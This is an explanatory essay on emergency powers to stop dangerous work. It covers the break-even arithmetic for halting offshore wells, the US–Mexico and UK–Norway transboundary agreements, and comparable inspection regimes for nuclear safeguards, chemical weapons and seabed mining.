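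Suppose, for illustration, that stopping work on a well for 12 hours costs $3.5 million and a blowout would do $10 billion of harm. The break-even probability of a blowout is then 0.035 per cent ($3.5 million divided by $10 billion), or about one in 2,860. An inspector who is 99.9 per cent sure that the well is fine should still want the work stopped, because the remaining 0.1 per cent chance is above break-even.

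This follows from how unequal the two possible mistakes are. The loss from a needless 12-hour stop is limited, and part of it is only delay, since the oil is still in the rock the next day. The damage from a blowout has no such limit, and the International Law Commission notes that compensation after an accident "often cannot restore the situation" that existed before. The 12 hours also give the crew time to run tests, after which the inspectors can decide again with better evidence.

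The Commission's definition of risk combines the first two quantities in the same way. It includes a high probability of significant harm and a low probability of disastrous harm, but excludes a very low probability of merely significant harm. The two governments consider the cost to the host state afterwards, when they look for an "equitable balance of interests".

Longer stops need more justification. At the same invented rate of $7 million a day, and with the same $10 billion blowout, the break-even probability rises as follows:

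| Length of the stop | Cost | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | $3.5 million | 0.035% |
| 1 week | $49 million | 0.49% |
| 30 days | $210 million | 2.1% |
| 6 months | about $1.3 billion | about 13% |

An inspector's impression can be enough to justify stopping work on a platform for the first night, but by the end of a month, the side that wants it shut should have evidence that the other side's engineers can check. The documented explanations in the 2001 articles and the Watercourses Convention therefore seem reasonable, since those procedures can delay a project for months. Requiring the same paperwork under the emergency clauses would defeat their purpose, because a stop may last only hours.

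### Where the calculation misleads

Nobody can tell by looking at a well whether its chance of a blowout is 0.01 per cent, which is below the break-even point, or 0.1 per cent, which is well above it. The two governments could therefore agree in advance on a list of signs that always justify a short stop, such as a well that keeps flowing after the pumps stop. The Commission decided against listing hazardous activities in its articles because any list would leave things out and go out of date. A list of warning signs would have the same weakness, so it should add to the inspector's judgement rather than replace it.

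Repeated stops are a bigger problem. If inspectors always acted at the break-even probability, they would order about 2,860 stops for every blowout they prevented. At 12 hours each, that is almost four years of lost work. Preventing the blowout would still make up for the lost work, but no government would keep such a treaty, and crews would stop taking the alarms seriously long before then. The same evidence also cannot justify the same stop twice, because if the crew spends 12 hours testing the well and finds nothing, the probability of an accident has fallen.

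The simple formula also leaves out the risk of stopping. Suppose an abrupt halt has a 0.1 per cent chance of causing the blowout. That adds $10 million to the expected cost of stopping and nearly quadruples the break-even probability, from 0.035 to 0.135 per cent. A partial stop can often avoid that risk, but the inspector has to know which operations must keep running.

Finally, the formula includes every country's costs, but the person making the request may consider only her own country's. Suppose 40 per cent of the harm from a blowout would fall on Mexico and 60 per cent on the United States, which would also bear the whole cost of a stop. Mexico would then gain from any stop, however unlikely the accident. The United States would want a stop only if the probability of a blowout were above 0.058 per cent, a threshold that is too high once Mexico's share of the harm is included. If the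 two countries also split the cost 40 to 60, both would have a threshold of 0.035 per cent. Unitisation has a similar effect because it spreads the losses. If only the host state pays for a stop, it has good reason to discount the inspecting state's warnings.

### A gas alarm, a disputed gauge and a missing certificate

Suppose a gas detector sounds in a compressor room, and the crew mutes it because it gave a false alarm last week. An explosion could kill people within minutes. The alarm is weak evidence because detectors do fail, but a one-hour stop would give time to check the room with a hand-held instrument. At the earlier rate, that hour costs about $290,000. Even if an explosion would do only $2 billion of harm, the break-even probability is about one in 7,000. The case meets the threshold under both treaties if the inspector cannot reach the people she would otherwise have to consult.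 On most platforms, an automatic system would probably shut the compressor down before she could request a stop, so her power matters mainly when someone has switched that system off.

The decision is harder when two gauges on the same well disagree. One shows the pressure climbing, as it would if gas were entering, and the other is steady. The Mexican inspector trusts the first gauge and puts the chance of a blowout at 5 per cent. Her US colleague thinks that gauge is broken and puts the chance at 0.2 per cent. Both estimates are above the 0.035 per cent threshold, so on the illustrative numbers both of them should want the 12-hour stop. They can argue about the gauge after the drilling has stopped. He would have a good reason to refuse if stopping were itself dangerous, or if someone could test the gauge in ten minutes.

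It is less clear whether the US–Mexico clause covers his position. Few people would say that a stop "appears necessary" when they are 99.8 per cent sure that nothing is wrong. He could reply that the stop is necessary to remove the risk, and that one chance in 500 of a blowout is far more than anyone accepted when they approved the well. That reading is defensible, but a cautious official might not want to rely on it. The British and Norwegian drafters' word, "expedient", is more useful here because a stop can be expedient whenever it is expected to prevent more loss than it causes.

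Suppose the inspector cannot find the certificate for the latest test of the blowout preventer, the stack of valves that can seal the well in an emergency. The possible harm is as serious as before. The missing certificate is some evidence that the crew skipped the test, though it was more likely misfiled. But the well is stable and the agencies open in the morning, so the case is not urgent and she should use the ordinary procedure.

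The expected-cost formula on its own could wrongly favour a stop here, since there might well be more than one chance in 2,860 that the valves are faulty and that the well will need them. The formula compares stopping with doing nothing, but the inspector has the cheaper option of asking for a new test. A port inspector would do much the same, treating a missing certificate as grounds for a closer look at the ship. The answer changes if the crew plans to drill into high-pressure rock before dawn without testing the valves first. The inspector then has a few hours to prevent a serious danger, and if neither agency answers the telephone, the missing certificate is enough to justify an emergency request.

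## What obliges the host state and the operator to stop

When the Mexican inspector on the US platform asks for an emergency stop, her request creates a duty for the United States but not for the company drilling the well, which did not sign the agreement. The platform manager does not break the law merely by ignoring her request. His duty to stop begins when the US inspector orders it. *30 CFR Part 250*, the rules of the US offshore safety regulator, the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement, requires operators to conduct all their operations according to the bureau's orders.

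A stop therefore needs an agreement that obliges the United States to act, a US law that lets an official give the order, and another that makes the operator obey. The hydrocarbon agreement binds the United States, although the Obama administration sought simple majorities in both houses of Congress rather than the two-thirds Senate vote required for a treaty. The House Committee on Natural Resources' *Outer Continental Shelf Transboundary Hydrocarbon Agreements Authorization Act* (2013) notes that this choice does not affect the agreement's status in international law. Congress approved the agreement in December 2013, and it took effect in July 2014.

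### Who may stop work on a US platform

In the same law, the US Code's *Transboundary hydrocarbon agreements* (2018) authorises the Secretary of the Interior to ensure that only the bureau's inspection staff, other federal personnel whom the bureau designates, the operator and the leaseholder have the power to stop work on installations attached to the US seabed. This excludes Mexican inspectors. The restriction fits the US–Mexico procedure, in which the host's own inspector gives the order, but would rule out the British–Norwegian procedure.

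The Interior Department seems to have thought it already had the powers it needed to stop work. At the hearing recorded in the Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources' *Transboundary Hydrocarbon Reservoirs* (2013), Tommy Beaudreau, a senior department official, listed the new legal authority that the agreement required. He asked for authority to approve joint development, share confidential data and take part in disputes, but not for authority to stop work.

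A US inspector aboard a platform can cite the operator for a violation and shut down a piece of equipment or the whole facility. A dangerous well usually involves a violation, because the rules require operators to keep wells under control at all times. If nobody has broken a rule, the bureau's regional supervisor can suspend the work from shore. The regulation, as FindLaw published it in January 2025, allows this when activities threaten "serious, irreparable, or immediate harm or damage". It includes threats to property, mineral deposits and fish, so it covers every harm in the US–Mexico emergency clause and several others.

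The supervisor can then make the operator study the cause of the hazard and ways to reduce it, normally at the operator's expense. According to the Code of Federal Regulations' *What additional requirements may the Regional Supervisor order*, the bureau makes the results available to other interested parties. Those parties would presumably include Mexico, which would otherwise have to rely on what the US agency chose to tell it.

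US rules also require operators to let any of their employees or contractors stop a job that poses an imminent risk of death, serious injury or significant environmental harm. The Mexican inspector is neither, so the rule doesn't let her stop the work. If she can't reach a US inspector, her best chance may be to convince someone on the crew to stop it.

She may well have trouble reaching a host inspector. Jacqueline Savitz of Oceana, a conservation group, told the Senate committee that the United States had one inspector for every 29 offshore rigs, compared with one for about every three rigs in Britain and roughly one per rig in Norway. Oceana opposed the agreement and the figures date from 2013, but a procedure that depends on finding the host's inspector is poorly suited to a country with so few. The bureau could help by designating other federal officers, such as Coast Guard personnel,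 to give the order.

Savitz also argued that the fines were too small to matter. In 2013 the maximum civil penalty was $40,000 per violation per day, and operating a rig like the Deepwater Horizon cost about $1 million a day. On those figures, an operator that drilled through a 12-hour stop would save $500,000 and pay $40,000. The government has since raised the maximum only to keep up with inflation.

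But anyone who knowingly and wilfully violates a federal offshore safety order commits a crime, for which a court can impose up to ten years in prison. The supervisor can also suspend the work for the disobedience itself, according to eCFR's *When may the Regional Supervisor direct an SOO or SOP* (current in July 2026). At $1 million a day, one hour of suspension costs the operator more than a full day of the 2013 fine.

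If the visitor is American and the platform is Mexican, the order to stop has to come from Mexico's offshore safety agency, ASEA. Its 2014 founding law lets it suspend work or close an installation that presents a "critical risk" to safety or the environment.

### What "as authorized under national law" excuses

Under the US–Mexico clause, the host's inspector "shall, as authorized under national law," order the stop. If this means that the United States promised to stop the well only as far as its law allows, it would not breach the treaty by failing to stop the well when US law gave nobody the power to do so. Without a breach, Mexico could not rely on Article 27 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, under which a state normally cannot use its own laws to excuse breaching a treaty. That rule also binds countries outside the Convention, such as the United States, as customary law.

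The phrase could instead mean "in the way that national law provides". US law would then determine which official gives the order and in what form, but the United States would still have to make sure that somebody could give it. Other articles in the text that the US State Department released give this reading some support. When the drafters wanted national law to limit a duty, they usually wrote "subject to its national law", as they did for the exchange of drilling notices and workers' access to platforms. For confidential data they wrote "to the extent consistent with their national laws", but they used neither phrase for the emergency stop.

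The difference in phrasing is weak evidence, since several people probably drafted the agreement and may not have compared every article. A more modest reading seems right: the host state may apply reasonable limits in its own law, including limits on which officials can shut down a well, but it would break the agreement if it had no power to shut one down or repealed that power after signing. States must perform their treaties in good faith, and if the host state could lack or repeal the power, the word "shall" would impose no obligation.

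Under current US law, the phrase should rarely prevent a stop. Under the regulation, the supervisor "may" suspend dangerous work, and where he has that choice, the agreement obliges the United States to see that he does so. The case is harder when the US official doubts the danger. The test in the regulation is whether the activity poses a threat, and a trained colleague's report that a well is still flowing is evidence of one, even if the official reads the signs differently. A US court would probably accept that report as a reasonable basis for a short stop. It would be less likely to accept the stop if the official wrote in his log that he saw no danger and had stopped the work only because a visitor asked.

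The Interior Department could remove most of this doubt by telling its inspectors in advance to treat a Mexican request as enough evidence to stop work for a few hours. Without such an instruction, an inspector has to work out during an emergency how an international agreement relates to a federal regulation.

### A British order on a Norwegian platform

British and Norwegian inspectors have ample powers to stop dangerous work on their own side of the boundary. Under the Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974, a British inspector can serve a prohibition notice on anyone whose activities he believes involve a risk of serious personal injury. The notice can take effect immediately, and an appeal does not suspend it unless the tribunal says so. Anyone who ignores it can go to prison for up to two years. Norway's Petroleum Act of 1996 puts the first duty on the operator, who must suspend activities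 after an accident for as long as safety requires. The Norwegian authorities can also order a suspension.

Moody and Ringøen (2023), in *Comparison of HSE Regulations of UKCS & NCS*, a joint presentation by officials of the two safety regulators, explain that the British safety rules protect only people, while the Norwegian ones also protect the environment. A Norwegian inspector who sees oil leaking from a British platform must therefore first work out which British regulator to contact. This difference may also help explain why the 2005 emergency clause leaves out pollution and refers to "serious personal injury", the same harm that justifies a British prohibition notice.

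It is less obvious how a British inspector's order could bind a Norwegian platform. Her prohibition notices do not apply there, because Article 1.3 of the treaty, in the UK Government's printed text, puts every installation on the Norwegian shelf under Norwegian jurisdiction. Under the emergency clause she may order a halt, but the clause is addressed to the two governments, and in both countries a treaty does not normally create duties for companies until domestic law gives it effect.

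Norway could do that in several ways. It could require operators, by regulation or as a condition of their licences, to obey emergency orders from either country's inspectors. It could appoint British inspectors as its own for this purpose. A Norwegian official could also repeat the British order by telephone, but this would lose the speed that the clause was meant to provide, and the clause applies only when the inspectors cannot consult each other.

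The treaty doesn't specify which method to use. Article 1.6 requires the two regulators to agree on procedures for consultation, information and access, but it doesn't mention procedures for giving or enforcing a stop order. Article 1.5 requires them to develop emergency measures, and an arrangement on stop orders would fit there. Each regulator would need to give the other a list of its authorised inspectors, so that a platform manager who gets an order from an inspector he doesn't know can check that she is entitled to give it.

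If Norwegian law gave her order no effect, Norway would have a weak defence against a British complaint. Unlike its US–Mexico counterpart, the clause contains no reservation for national law, so the rule in Article 27 applies in full. Lawyers also avoid reading a treaty in a way that makes a power it grants pointless, and a power to give orders would be pointless if nobody had to obey them.

A sensible platform manager would stop anyway. Norwegian law already requires him to operate safely, and after an accident a prosecutor would ask why he carried on after an inspector told him to stop. The legal gap matters more if the well turns out to be sound and the companies argue about who should pay for the lost day.

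### After a refusal

If the US inspector refuses the Mexican request and the drilling continues, the disagreement goes to the executive agencies, which have no deadline for settling it. If they cannot settle it, Mexico can ask in writing for consultations, which must begin within 20 days. If 120 days pass without a solution, Mexico has the next 30 days to go to arbitration. The process is shorter if the agencies refer the dispute to the joint commission. If the commission has not resolved it in 60 days, either government can go straight to arbitration.

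The agreement sets no deadline for the arbitrators and leaves the joint commission to design the procedure. Winning the case does not guarantee that the work stops, because Article 14(7) calls the result a "final recommendation", which the commission has 30 days to consider. If the commission's two members still disagree, the dispute returns to the two governments.

The governments agreed to let an independent expert decide whether an oil reservoir crosses the boundary and how to divide its production. Neither country can reject the expert's decision, but the agreement gives the expert no authority over safety.

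Article 14(8) might help Mexico sooner. Once a dispute is before the joint commission, both governments must refrain from action that would foreseeably prejudice the eventual decision. Mexico could argue that this forbids the United States from letting the crew keep drilling, because a decision to stop would come too late if the well had already blown out. The United States would reply that letting an operator work under an existing permit is not an action.

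Mexico has a better argument if the work has stopped and the US agency wants to restart it, because authorising a restart is plainly an action. The emergency clause protects each country's right to authorise a restart only from limits in "this paragraph", so Article 14(8) could still restrict that right. The argument seems sound, but nobody has the authority to rule on it before the crew starts drilling again.

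Britain and Norway agreed to a stronger procedure. If they disagree about how the treaty applies, either government can take the matter to a five-member Conciliation Board. Each government picks two members, and those four choose a chair from a third country. If a government does not pick its members within a month, or the four cannot agree on a chair within another month, the President of the International Court of Justice can make the choice. The board decides by simple majority and its decisions bind both governments, whereas conciliators usually only propose a settlement.

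| | US–Mexico arbitration | US–Mexico expert | UK–Norway Conciliation Board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covers a dispute about a safety stop | Yes | No | Yes |
| When a government can turn to it | After 60 days at the joint commission, or 120 days after asking for talks | Usually after 60 days at the joint commission | As soon as the governments fail to agree |
| Time allowed for a decision | No limit stated | Usually 180 days from appointment | "Reasonable" |
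| Binding | No | Yes | Yes |

The board could decide whether an inspector misused her power, and its decision would guide the next inspector. But it would meet too late to help with the well itself, because an uncooperative government can delay the first meeting by about two months, and even two willing governments would need days to find its five members.

### Remedies in general international law

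General international law also offers remedies when a state breaks a treaty. Under the rules of state responsibility, which the International Law Commission published in another set of articles in 2001, an official's refusal counts as an act of the state. If the refusal broke the agreement, the United States would have to end the breach and make full reparation, mostly in money after a blowout. Mexico would have to show that a stop at 2.25 would have prevented the accident. It would also need a court or tribunal to hear the claim, and the agreement does not provide one that can give a binding judgment on safety.

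Mexico could put pressure on the United States sooner by taking countermeasures, which are normally illegal acts that a state may take to make another state comply with its obligations. For example, Mexico could withhold the reports on drilling near the boundary that it owes under the agreement. Mexico must normally demand compliance and offer to negotiate first, though in an urgent case it can skip some of these steps to protect its rights. The countermeasure must be proportionate and, as far as possible, reversible. Withholding reports might worry officials in Washington within a few weeks, but it would not stop work on the well that night. Barring US inspectors from Mexican platforms would be worse, because it would make those platforms less safe.

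Countermeasures cannot involve force, so Mexico may not send a naval crew to shut the well. It might plead necessity, a narrow defence for a state that has no other way to protect an essential interest from grave and imminent danger. The nearest precedent is the *Torrey Canyon*, a Liberian tanker that ran aground off Cornwall in 1967. Britain bombed the wreck outside its territorial waters to burn off the oil, and other governments did not protest. A 1969 convention lets coastal states intervene on the high seas after such accidents, but it excludes installations that drill for oil and gas. Seizing a working platform with a crew aboard would also be much harder to justify than bombing an abandoned ship.

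Finally, a state can suspend a treaty if the other side commits a material breach, meaning one that violates a provision essential to the treaty's purpose. A single refusal to stop a well might not qualify, since the main purpose of this agreement is to develop shared oil fields. The Vienna Convention also gives the other side at least three months to object, except in cases of special urgency. To leave the agreement, Mexico would have to give 180 days' notice, and the agreement would still govern any joint field already in operation. Either suspending or leaving the agreement could end Mexico's right to send an inspector.

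### Why a host state might comply anyway

A defender of the agreement could say that none of this matters much, because neighbours who share an oil field have good reasons to cooperate. US officials made a similar argument in 2013. Beaudreau told the senators that the commercial incentives for joint development were so strong that companies would rarely develop a field alone. Carlos Pascual of the State Department warned that Mexico would think the United States had reneged if Congress failed to approve the agreement in time, and noted that energy trade between the two countries had reached $65 billion in 2012.

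The money at stake along the boundary was much smaller. Hagerty and Uzel (2013), in *Proposed U.S.-Mexico Transboundary Hydrocarbons Agreement*, report that the Interior Department expected $50 million in revenue from the area in 2014, compared with $6.9 billion from all federal offshore energy in 2012. In an estimate printed by the House Committee on Natural Resources, the Congressional Budget Office expected the House bill to bring in only $25 million over ten years. At Savitz's figure for daily drilling costs, that would pay for 25 days. A producing field would be worth far more, but that wouldn't clearly make a stop more likely. Both countries lose money when a shared field shuts down, so both have a reason to hope the inspector is wrong.

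Repeated dealings are a better reason to comply. A US inspector who dismisses a Mexican warning this month may need Mexico's help on a Mexican platform next month. This incentive is strongest when each country hosts inspectors about as often as it sends them, as Britain and Norway could expect to do. But in 2013, Beaudreau said that there was no production on the Mexican side of the Gulf boundary, where the state oil company Pemex had drilled two exploration wells. The United States would mostly have received requests rather than made them, so it had less to fear from a Mexican refusal in return.

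Reputation also affects governments over years, while the decision on the platform belongs to one person who has just been woken. He probably worries most about being blamed. If he stops the drilling and the well is sound, the operator will complain about a lost night, but if he refuses and the well blows out, investigators will ask him about the request he turned down. The Mexican inspector should therefore make her request in writing and note the time, even if she has already made it aloud.

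The agreement could make more use of this pressure. The inspectors must report a stop to the executive agencies within four hours, but they have no deadline for reporting a refusal. The two governments could add one without amending the agreement, because Article 18 leaves the inspection procedures to them. A rule that a refusal must reach both agencies within minutes, with the inspector's reasons, would give him cause to reconsider and might alert someone who could overrule him.

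## How nuclear, chemical and seabed regimes stop an activity

On a shared oil field, a single official can stop the work or ask a colleague who can. The large inspection treaties have many more members, some of them enemies. Their inspectors have no such power and report to a council of governments, which votes on whether to demand anything.

### Nuclear safeguards and paragraph 18

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries without nuclear weapons do not divert civilian nuclear material to make them. Each of these countries that joins the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) signs a safeguards agreement with the IAEA. The model for these agreements is the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), which lawyers usually call INFCIRC/153.

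An IAEA inspector at a reactor has less authority than the Mexican inspector has on the US platform. Under paragraph 87 of the model, she may not operate the plant or direct its staff. If she needs the operator to do something for her measurements, she has to ask. She must also avoid delaying the plant's work or affecting its safety.

Paragraph 18 gives a stronger power to the Agency's 35-country Board of Governors. After a report from the Director General, the Board may decide that some action by the state is "essential and urgent" to verify that nobody has diverted nuclear material to weapons. It can then call on the state to act without delay, even if a dispute procedure is under way.

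Without those last words, a state could use the dispute procedure to gain time. Disputes go to three arbitrators, whose decisions bind both sides. Each side has 30 days to name one arbitrator, and those two have another 30 days to choose the third. In the meantime, a government could move whatever it wanted to hide. Under paragraph 18, the state must act first, though it can still take its objection to the arbitrators.

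Paragraph 18 lets the Board demand only what the Agency needs for verification, such as access, records or samples. The Board could probably also tell a state to leave used fuel in place until inspectors have measured it, because moving the fuel would destroy evidence. It could not use paragraph 18 to close a reactor with a faulty cooling system.

The Agency's statute, reprinted in the NPT Briefing Book's *The International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026), lets the Board decide such questions by a simple majority of those present and voting, provided that two thirds of its members attend, and no country has a veto. Under paragraph 19, the Board can make a finding against a state if the Agency cannot verify that the state diverted nothing, even without proof of diversion. A state that locks inspectors out therefore gives the Board grounds for such a finding, although the Board must first give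 the state every reasonable opportunity to offer reassurance.

If the state still refuses, the Board reports the refusal to the UN Security Council. The Board can also cut off the Agency's technical assistance and ask for the return of materials that the Agency or its members supplied, but these measures don't shut down a plant that the state built for itself.

### North Korea, 1993

North Korea declared its nuclear material to the IAEA in May 1992. It said it had extracted plutonium from used reactor fuel only once, in 1990, and showed inspectors less than 100 grams. According to the *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993), the plutonium and the waste did not match each other or the declared history of the fuel. The IAEA could not tell whether the undeclared plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms.

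Fischer (1997), in *The DPRK's Violation of its NPT Safeguards Agreement with the IAEA*, recounts that US satellite images then showed two undeclared buildings of a kind that usually holds nuclear waste. Someone had planted trees to disguise them. Samples of the waste could have shown how much plutonium North Korea had really made. IAEA officials had visited one of the buildings in September 1992 but saw only a single storey, which was under military control. Later information pointed to another level below ground.

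On 9 February 1993 the Director General, Hans Blix, asked North Korea for a special inspection, and it refused. The Agency can seek a special inspection, in addition to its routine ones, when a state's information is inadequate. Access normally requires the state's agreement, unless the Board invokes paragraph 18. Romania's new government had invited a special inspection in 1992 to clear up what the fallen regime had done.

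The Board took up Blix's report on 22 February and decided three days later that access was essential and urgent. On 10 March North Korea replied that it could not yet consider receiving inspectors, because the United States and South Korea were holding a military exercise. Two days later it gave notice that it would leave the NPT. On 1 April the Board found North Korea in breach and reported it to the Security Council. On 11 May, 91 days after Blix's request, the Council voted 13 to 0 to "invite" North Korea to comply, with China and Pakistan abstaining.

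Fischer credits the Board with acting promptly and decisively, and for a 35-member committee it did. But the inspectors did not get in, and the worst loss of evidence came in May 1994, when North Korea unloaded the fuel from its reactor so hastily that nobody could reconstruct the history of the core. North Korea had rejected the Agency's proposal for unloading the fuel in a way that would have preserved the evidence. An enforceable order to leave the fuel alone for a few weeks would have been more useful than any of the resolutions. When the Board suspended technical assistance in June, North Korea gave notice within three days that it was leaving the Agency too.

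The work finally stopped because the United States offered North Korea energy aid in return. Under the Agreed Framework of October 1994, North Korea froze its nuclear programme, and the United States agreed to organise a consortium to supply two power reactors costing about $4 billion and to arrange deliveries of heavy oil. The Agency would have to wait at least five more years to see inside the two buildings. American critics objected that the deal rewarded North Korea for giving up something it should never have started, though in Fischer's account none of them had a credible alternative.

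### Iran, 2022 to 2026

In November 2022 the Board used the same formula against Iran, over traces of uranium at places Iran had not declared. On 12 June 2025 it found Iran in non-compliance, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC*. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined in later that month. Inspectors have had no access to key sites since.

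By June 2026 the Agency could not say how much enriched uranium Iran had or where it was. Before the strikes, the Agency had estimated that Iran held about 440 kilograms enriched to as much as 60 per cent, according to JNS's *IAEA board passes resolution demanding Iran nuclear reporting*. That amount would be enough for about ten weapons if enriched further. Anews' *IAEA board passes resolution demanding information on Irans uranium stocks* (2026) reported that the Board voted 21 to 3, with 10 abstentions, to call for complete information on nuclear material and all the access needed to check it.

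Iran did not comply, and in September 2026 the Board reported it to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years. 24 Chasa's *За първи път от 20 години МААЕ докладва Иран на ООН* gives the vote as 23 in favour, with China, Russia and Niger against and eight abstentions. One member did not vote because it had not paid its dues.

Iran, China and Russia argued that the Agency had no legal basis for the referral and was politicizing a technical question, according to LB.ua's *США провели через МАГАТЕ резолюцію щодо ядерної програми Ірану* (2026). Iran's foreign minister also raised a more practical objection, asking whether the Board was again providing political cover for an attack, as Tehran Times' *IAEA board passes anti-Iran resolution despite objections* reported in June. The Board wants to know where the uranium from the bombed sites is now. A government that expects more air strikes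 has a reason to keep that secret, whether or not it is building a weapon. President Trump has said he is ready to strike a fortified underground site near Natanz if it becomes a threat.

The Board in Vienna decides by simple majority, which makes it fairly quick and meant that China and Russia could not block the referral. But either country can veto a binding order at the Security Council, where a state might be forced to comply.

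North Korea and Iran are the hardest cases, and they may make paragraph 18 look weaker than it is. Some governments probably let inspectors in early because they know the Board could demand access, and nobody would record those cases as uses of the paragraph.

### Chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, makes it much harder to refuse an inspection. Under Article IX, any member that suspects another of a breach can demand a challenge inspection of any place under the other's jurisdiction, at short notice. The suspected state has no right to refuse. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) runs the treaty, and its 41-member Executive Council can call the inspection off only if, within 12 hours, three quarters of all its members vote that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. That takes 31 votes, so abstaining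 has the same effect as voting to let the inspection proceed. Neither the accuser nor the accused may vote.

The inspectors cannot stop the plant when they arrive. They can monitor the exits, but the host has up to 108 hours from their arrival in the country to let them inside the perimeter, and the host may cover sensitive equipment. The plant could therefore keep running, or clean up, for more than four days while the inspectors waited outside.

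No government appears to have requested a challenge inspection in almost three decades. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, says that states do not use the procedure when the violator has a powerful protector. That plausibly explains the case of Syria, which Russia protected, but not why nobody has challenged a country without such a protector. A government might also worry about revealing how it learned of the site, or about looking foolish if the inspectors found nothing.

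The Executive Council can ask a member state to put a situation right by a set date. The request needs the support of two thirds of all Council members, or 28 votes. It could presumably include halting production at a plant, but the Council cannot enforce it. If the member state misses the date, Article XII allows the conference of all member states to suspend that state's rights under the treaty. In more serious cases, the conference can recommend collective measures or take the matter to the Security Council.

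The main example is Syria, where OPCW investigators reported in April 2020 that there were reasonable grounds to believe the air force had used sarin and chlorine around the town of Ltamenah in March 2017. In July 2020 the Executive Council voted to give Syria 90 days to declare where it had made and stored the weapons, with 29 votes in favour, one more than needed. Syria did not comply, and in April 2021, four years after the attacks, the conference took away Syria's vote. Syria began to cooperate properly only after its government fell in December 2024.

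### Mining the deep seabed

The International Seabed Authority can give orders to companies as well as governments, because a company needs a contract with the Authority to explore the deep seabed. The company also needs a member state as its sponsor. Under Article 162(2)(w) of the Law of the Sea Convention, the Authority's 36-member Council may issue emergency orders, including orders to suspend operations, to prevent serious harm to the marine environment. Unlike the oil and gas clauses, this clause does not mention danger to the crew.

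A commission of experts can recommend an order, and the Council must treat the recommendation as a priority. Under a 1994 agreement that revised the mining part of the Convention, the Council first tries to reach consensus. If it fails, an order needs the support of two thirds of the members voting, and none of the Council's voting groups may have a majority against it. One group consists of four states chosen from the largest investors in seabed mining, so any three of them could block an order to stop work that the other 33 members wanted.

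The Council meets for only a few weeks a year, so the exploration regulations give the Secretary-General a temporary power to act. On learning of an incident that threatens serious harm, the Secretary-General must immediately take "practical and reasonable" measures, which last until the Council decides what to do, or for 90 days at most. Among these worldwide regimes, this power is the closest to the oil and gas clauses, because one official can act before governments discuss the matter. But the regulations expressly mention suspension only for the Council's own orders, so a company could argue that the Secretary-General may tell it to contain a spill but not to stop work.

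If a company ignores an emergency order, the Council can take practical measures itself or arrange for others to do so. Before testing its mining equipment, the company must guarantee that it has the money and technical means to comply with such orders. The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea's *Responsibilities and obligations of States with respect to activities in the Area* (2011) lists these guarantees among the direct obligations of sponsoring states. The tribunal's seabed chamber gave that opinion nearly nine months after the Council asked for it, although the Convention requires such opinions "as a matter of urgency".

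The Council does not appear to have issued an emergency order yet. Companies have so far only explored and tested, and the Authority's members still have to agree on rules for commercial mining. The Council missed its 2025 target for adopting them, and negotiations continued into 2026. A 2019 draft would have let the Authority's inspectors suspend mining by written instruction if they had reasonable grounds to believe there was a danger to anyone's health or safety, or a threat of serious harm to the environment. If that provision survives, the Authority would be the first worldwide body whose inspectors can stop dangerous work on the spot.

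The power would still not cover every mining company. The United States is not a member of the Authority, and in April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up seabed mining licences under American law. A company with only a US licence would have no contract with the Authority to obey.

### Iraq, 2002 and 2003

In Iraq, international inspectors could stop activity themselves. Resolution 1441, which the Security Council adopted unanimously on 8 November 2002, let UN and IAEA inspectors freeze a site by declaring an exclusion zone around it. Iraq then had to suspend all ground and air movement there so that nobody could change or remove anything. The inspectors could also, at their sole discretion, destroy banned weapons and close the facilities that produced them. They did not need a vote or have to show that anyone was in danger.

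The Security Council imposed these terms on Iraq without negotiation, acting under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which lets it bind a state without its consent when it finds a threat to peace. Iraq had been obliged to disarm since the ceasefire that ended the 1991 Gulf War, and the resolution called the new inspections its final opportunity to do so. American troops were gathering in the region while the inspectors worked.

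Iraq obeyed to a considerable extent. Blix, who by then led the UN inspectors, ruled in February 2003 that Iraq's Al Samoud 2 missiles flew farther than the permitted 150 kilometres and told Iraq to destroy them. Iraq had scrapped about 70 by the time the inspectors left on 18 March, and the invasion began two days later. The episode shows that inspectors can stop work in a hostile country if an army is ready to back them. It also gave other governments reason to doubt that obeying inspectors would keep them safe.

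### Who inspects whom

The Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University keeps a database of arms control agreements. At the centre's two-day research event in April 2026, several teams used the data to examine who carries out inspections. Andersson Sundén and colleagues counted 99 mechanisms for checking compliance in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. *Who Watches?*, by Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, uses the same 99 mechanisms but puts the number of agreements at 31.

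| Who inspects | Two-party treaties (61 mechanisms) | Treaties with more parties (38 mechanisms) |
|---|---|---|
| The parties inspect each other | 95% | 53% |
| An international body | 5% | 47% |

Of the 47 per cent, 26 points are for bodies that the treaty itself created, such as the OPCW, and 21 are for existing bodies that the parties used. Andersson Sundén and colleagues explain the pattern by the number of countries involved. Two countries can arrange to inspect each other, but hundreds of mutual inspections would be very hard to coordinate. They add that a state finds it harder to dismiss a neutral body's findings as political. That seems right in general, although Iran has dismissed the IAEA's findings as political.

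International bodies also carry out 9 of the 13 challenge inspections in the data, although they account for only 21 per cent of all the mechanisms. Chennery and colleagues take this as a sign that credible institutions matter most when the parties are adversaries. They may be right, but 13 cases is a small sample, and challenge inspections occur mostly in large treaties, which tend to have international inspectors anyway.

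The figures cover who may inspect, not who may order a stop, but they put the oil and gas agreements in context. Like nearly all pairs of countries in the data, Britain and Norway sent their own inspectors to each other's facilities, in this case platforms, but they were unusual in letting those inspectors give orders.

### Do shared profits explain the difference?

The regimes described so far only partly fit the explanation that states let a foreign inspector stop work when they share the profits and the safety standards, and refuse when they are rivals.

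| Regime | Do the states share the profits? | Do they share binding safety rules? | Can a foreign or international inspector stop the work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK–Norway, 2005 | In shared fields | No | Yes |
| US–Mexico, 2012 | In shared units | No | Only through the host's inspector |
| Greater Sunrise, 2003 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Nuclear safeguards | No | No | No |
| Chemical weapons | No | No | No |
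| Deep seabed | Once mining starts | Yes | Not yet |
| Iraq, 2002–03 | No | No | Yes |

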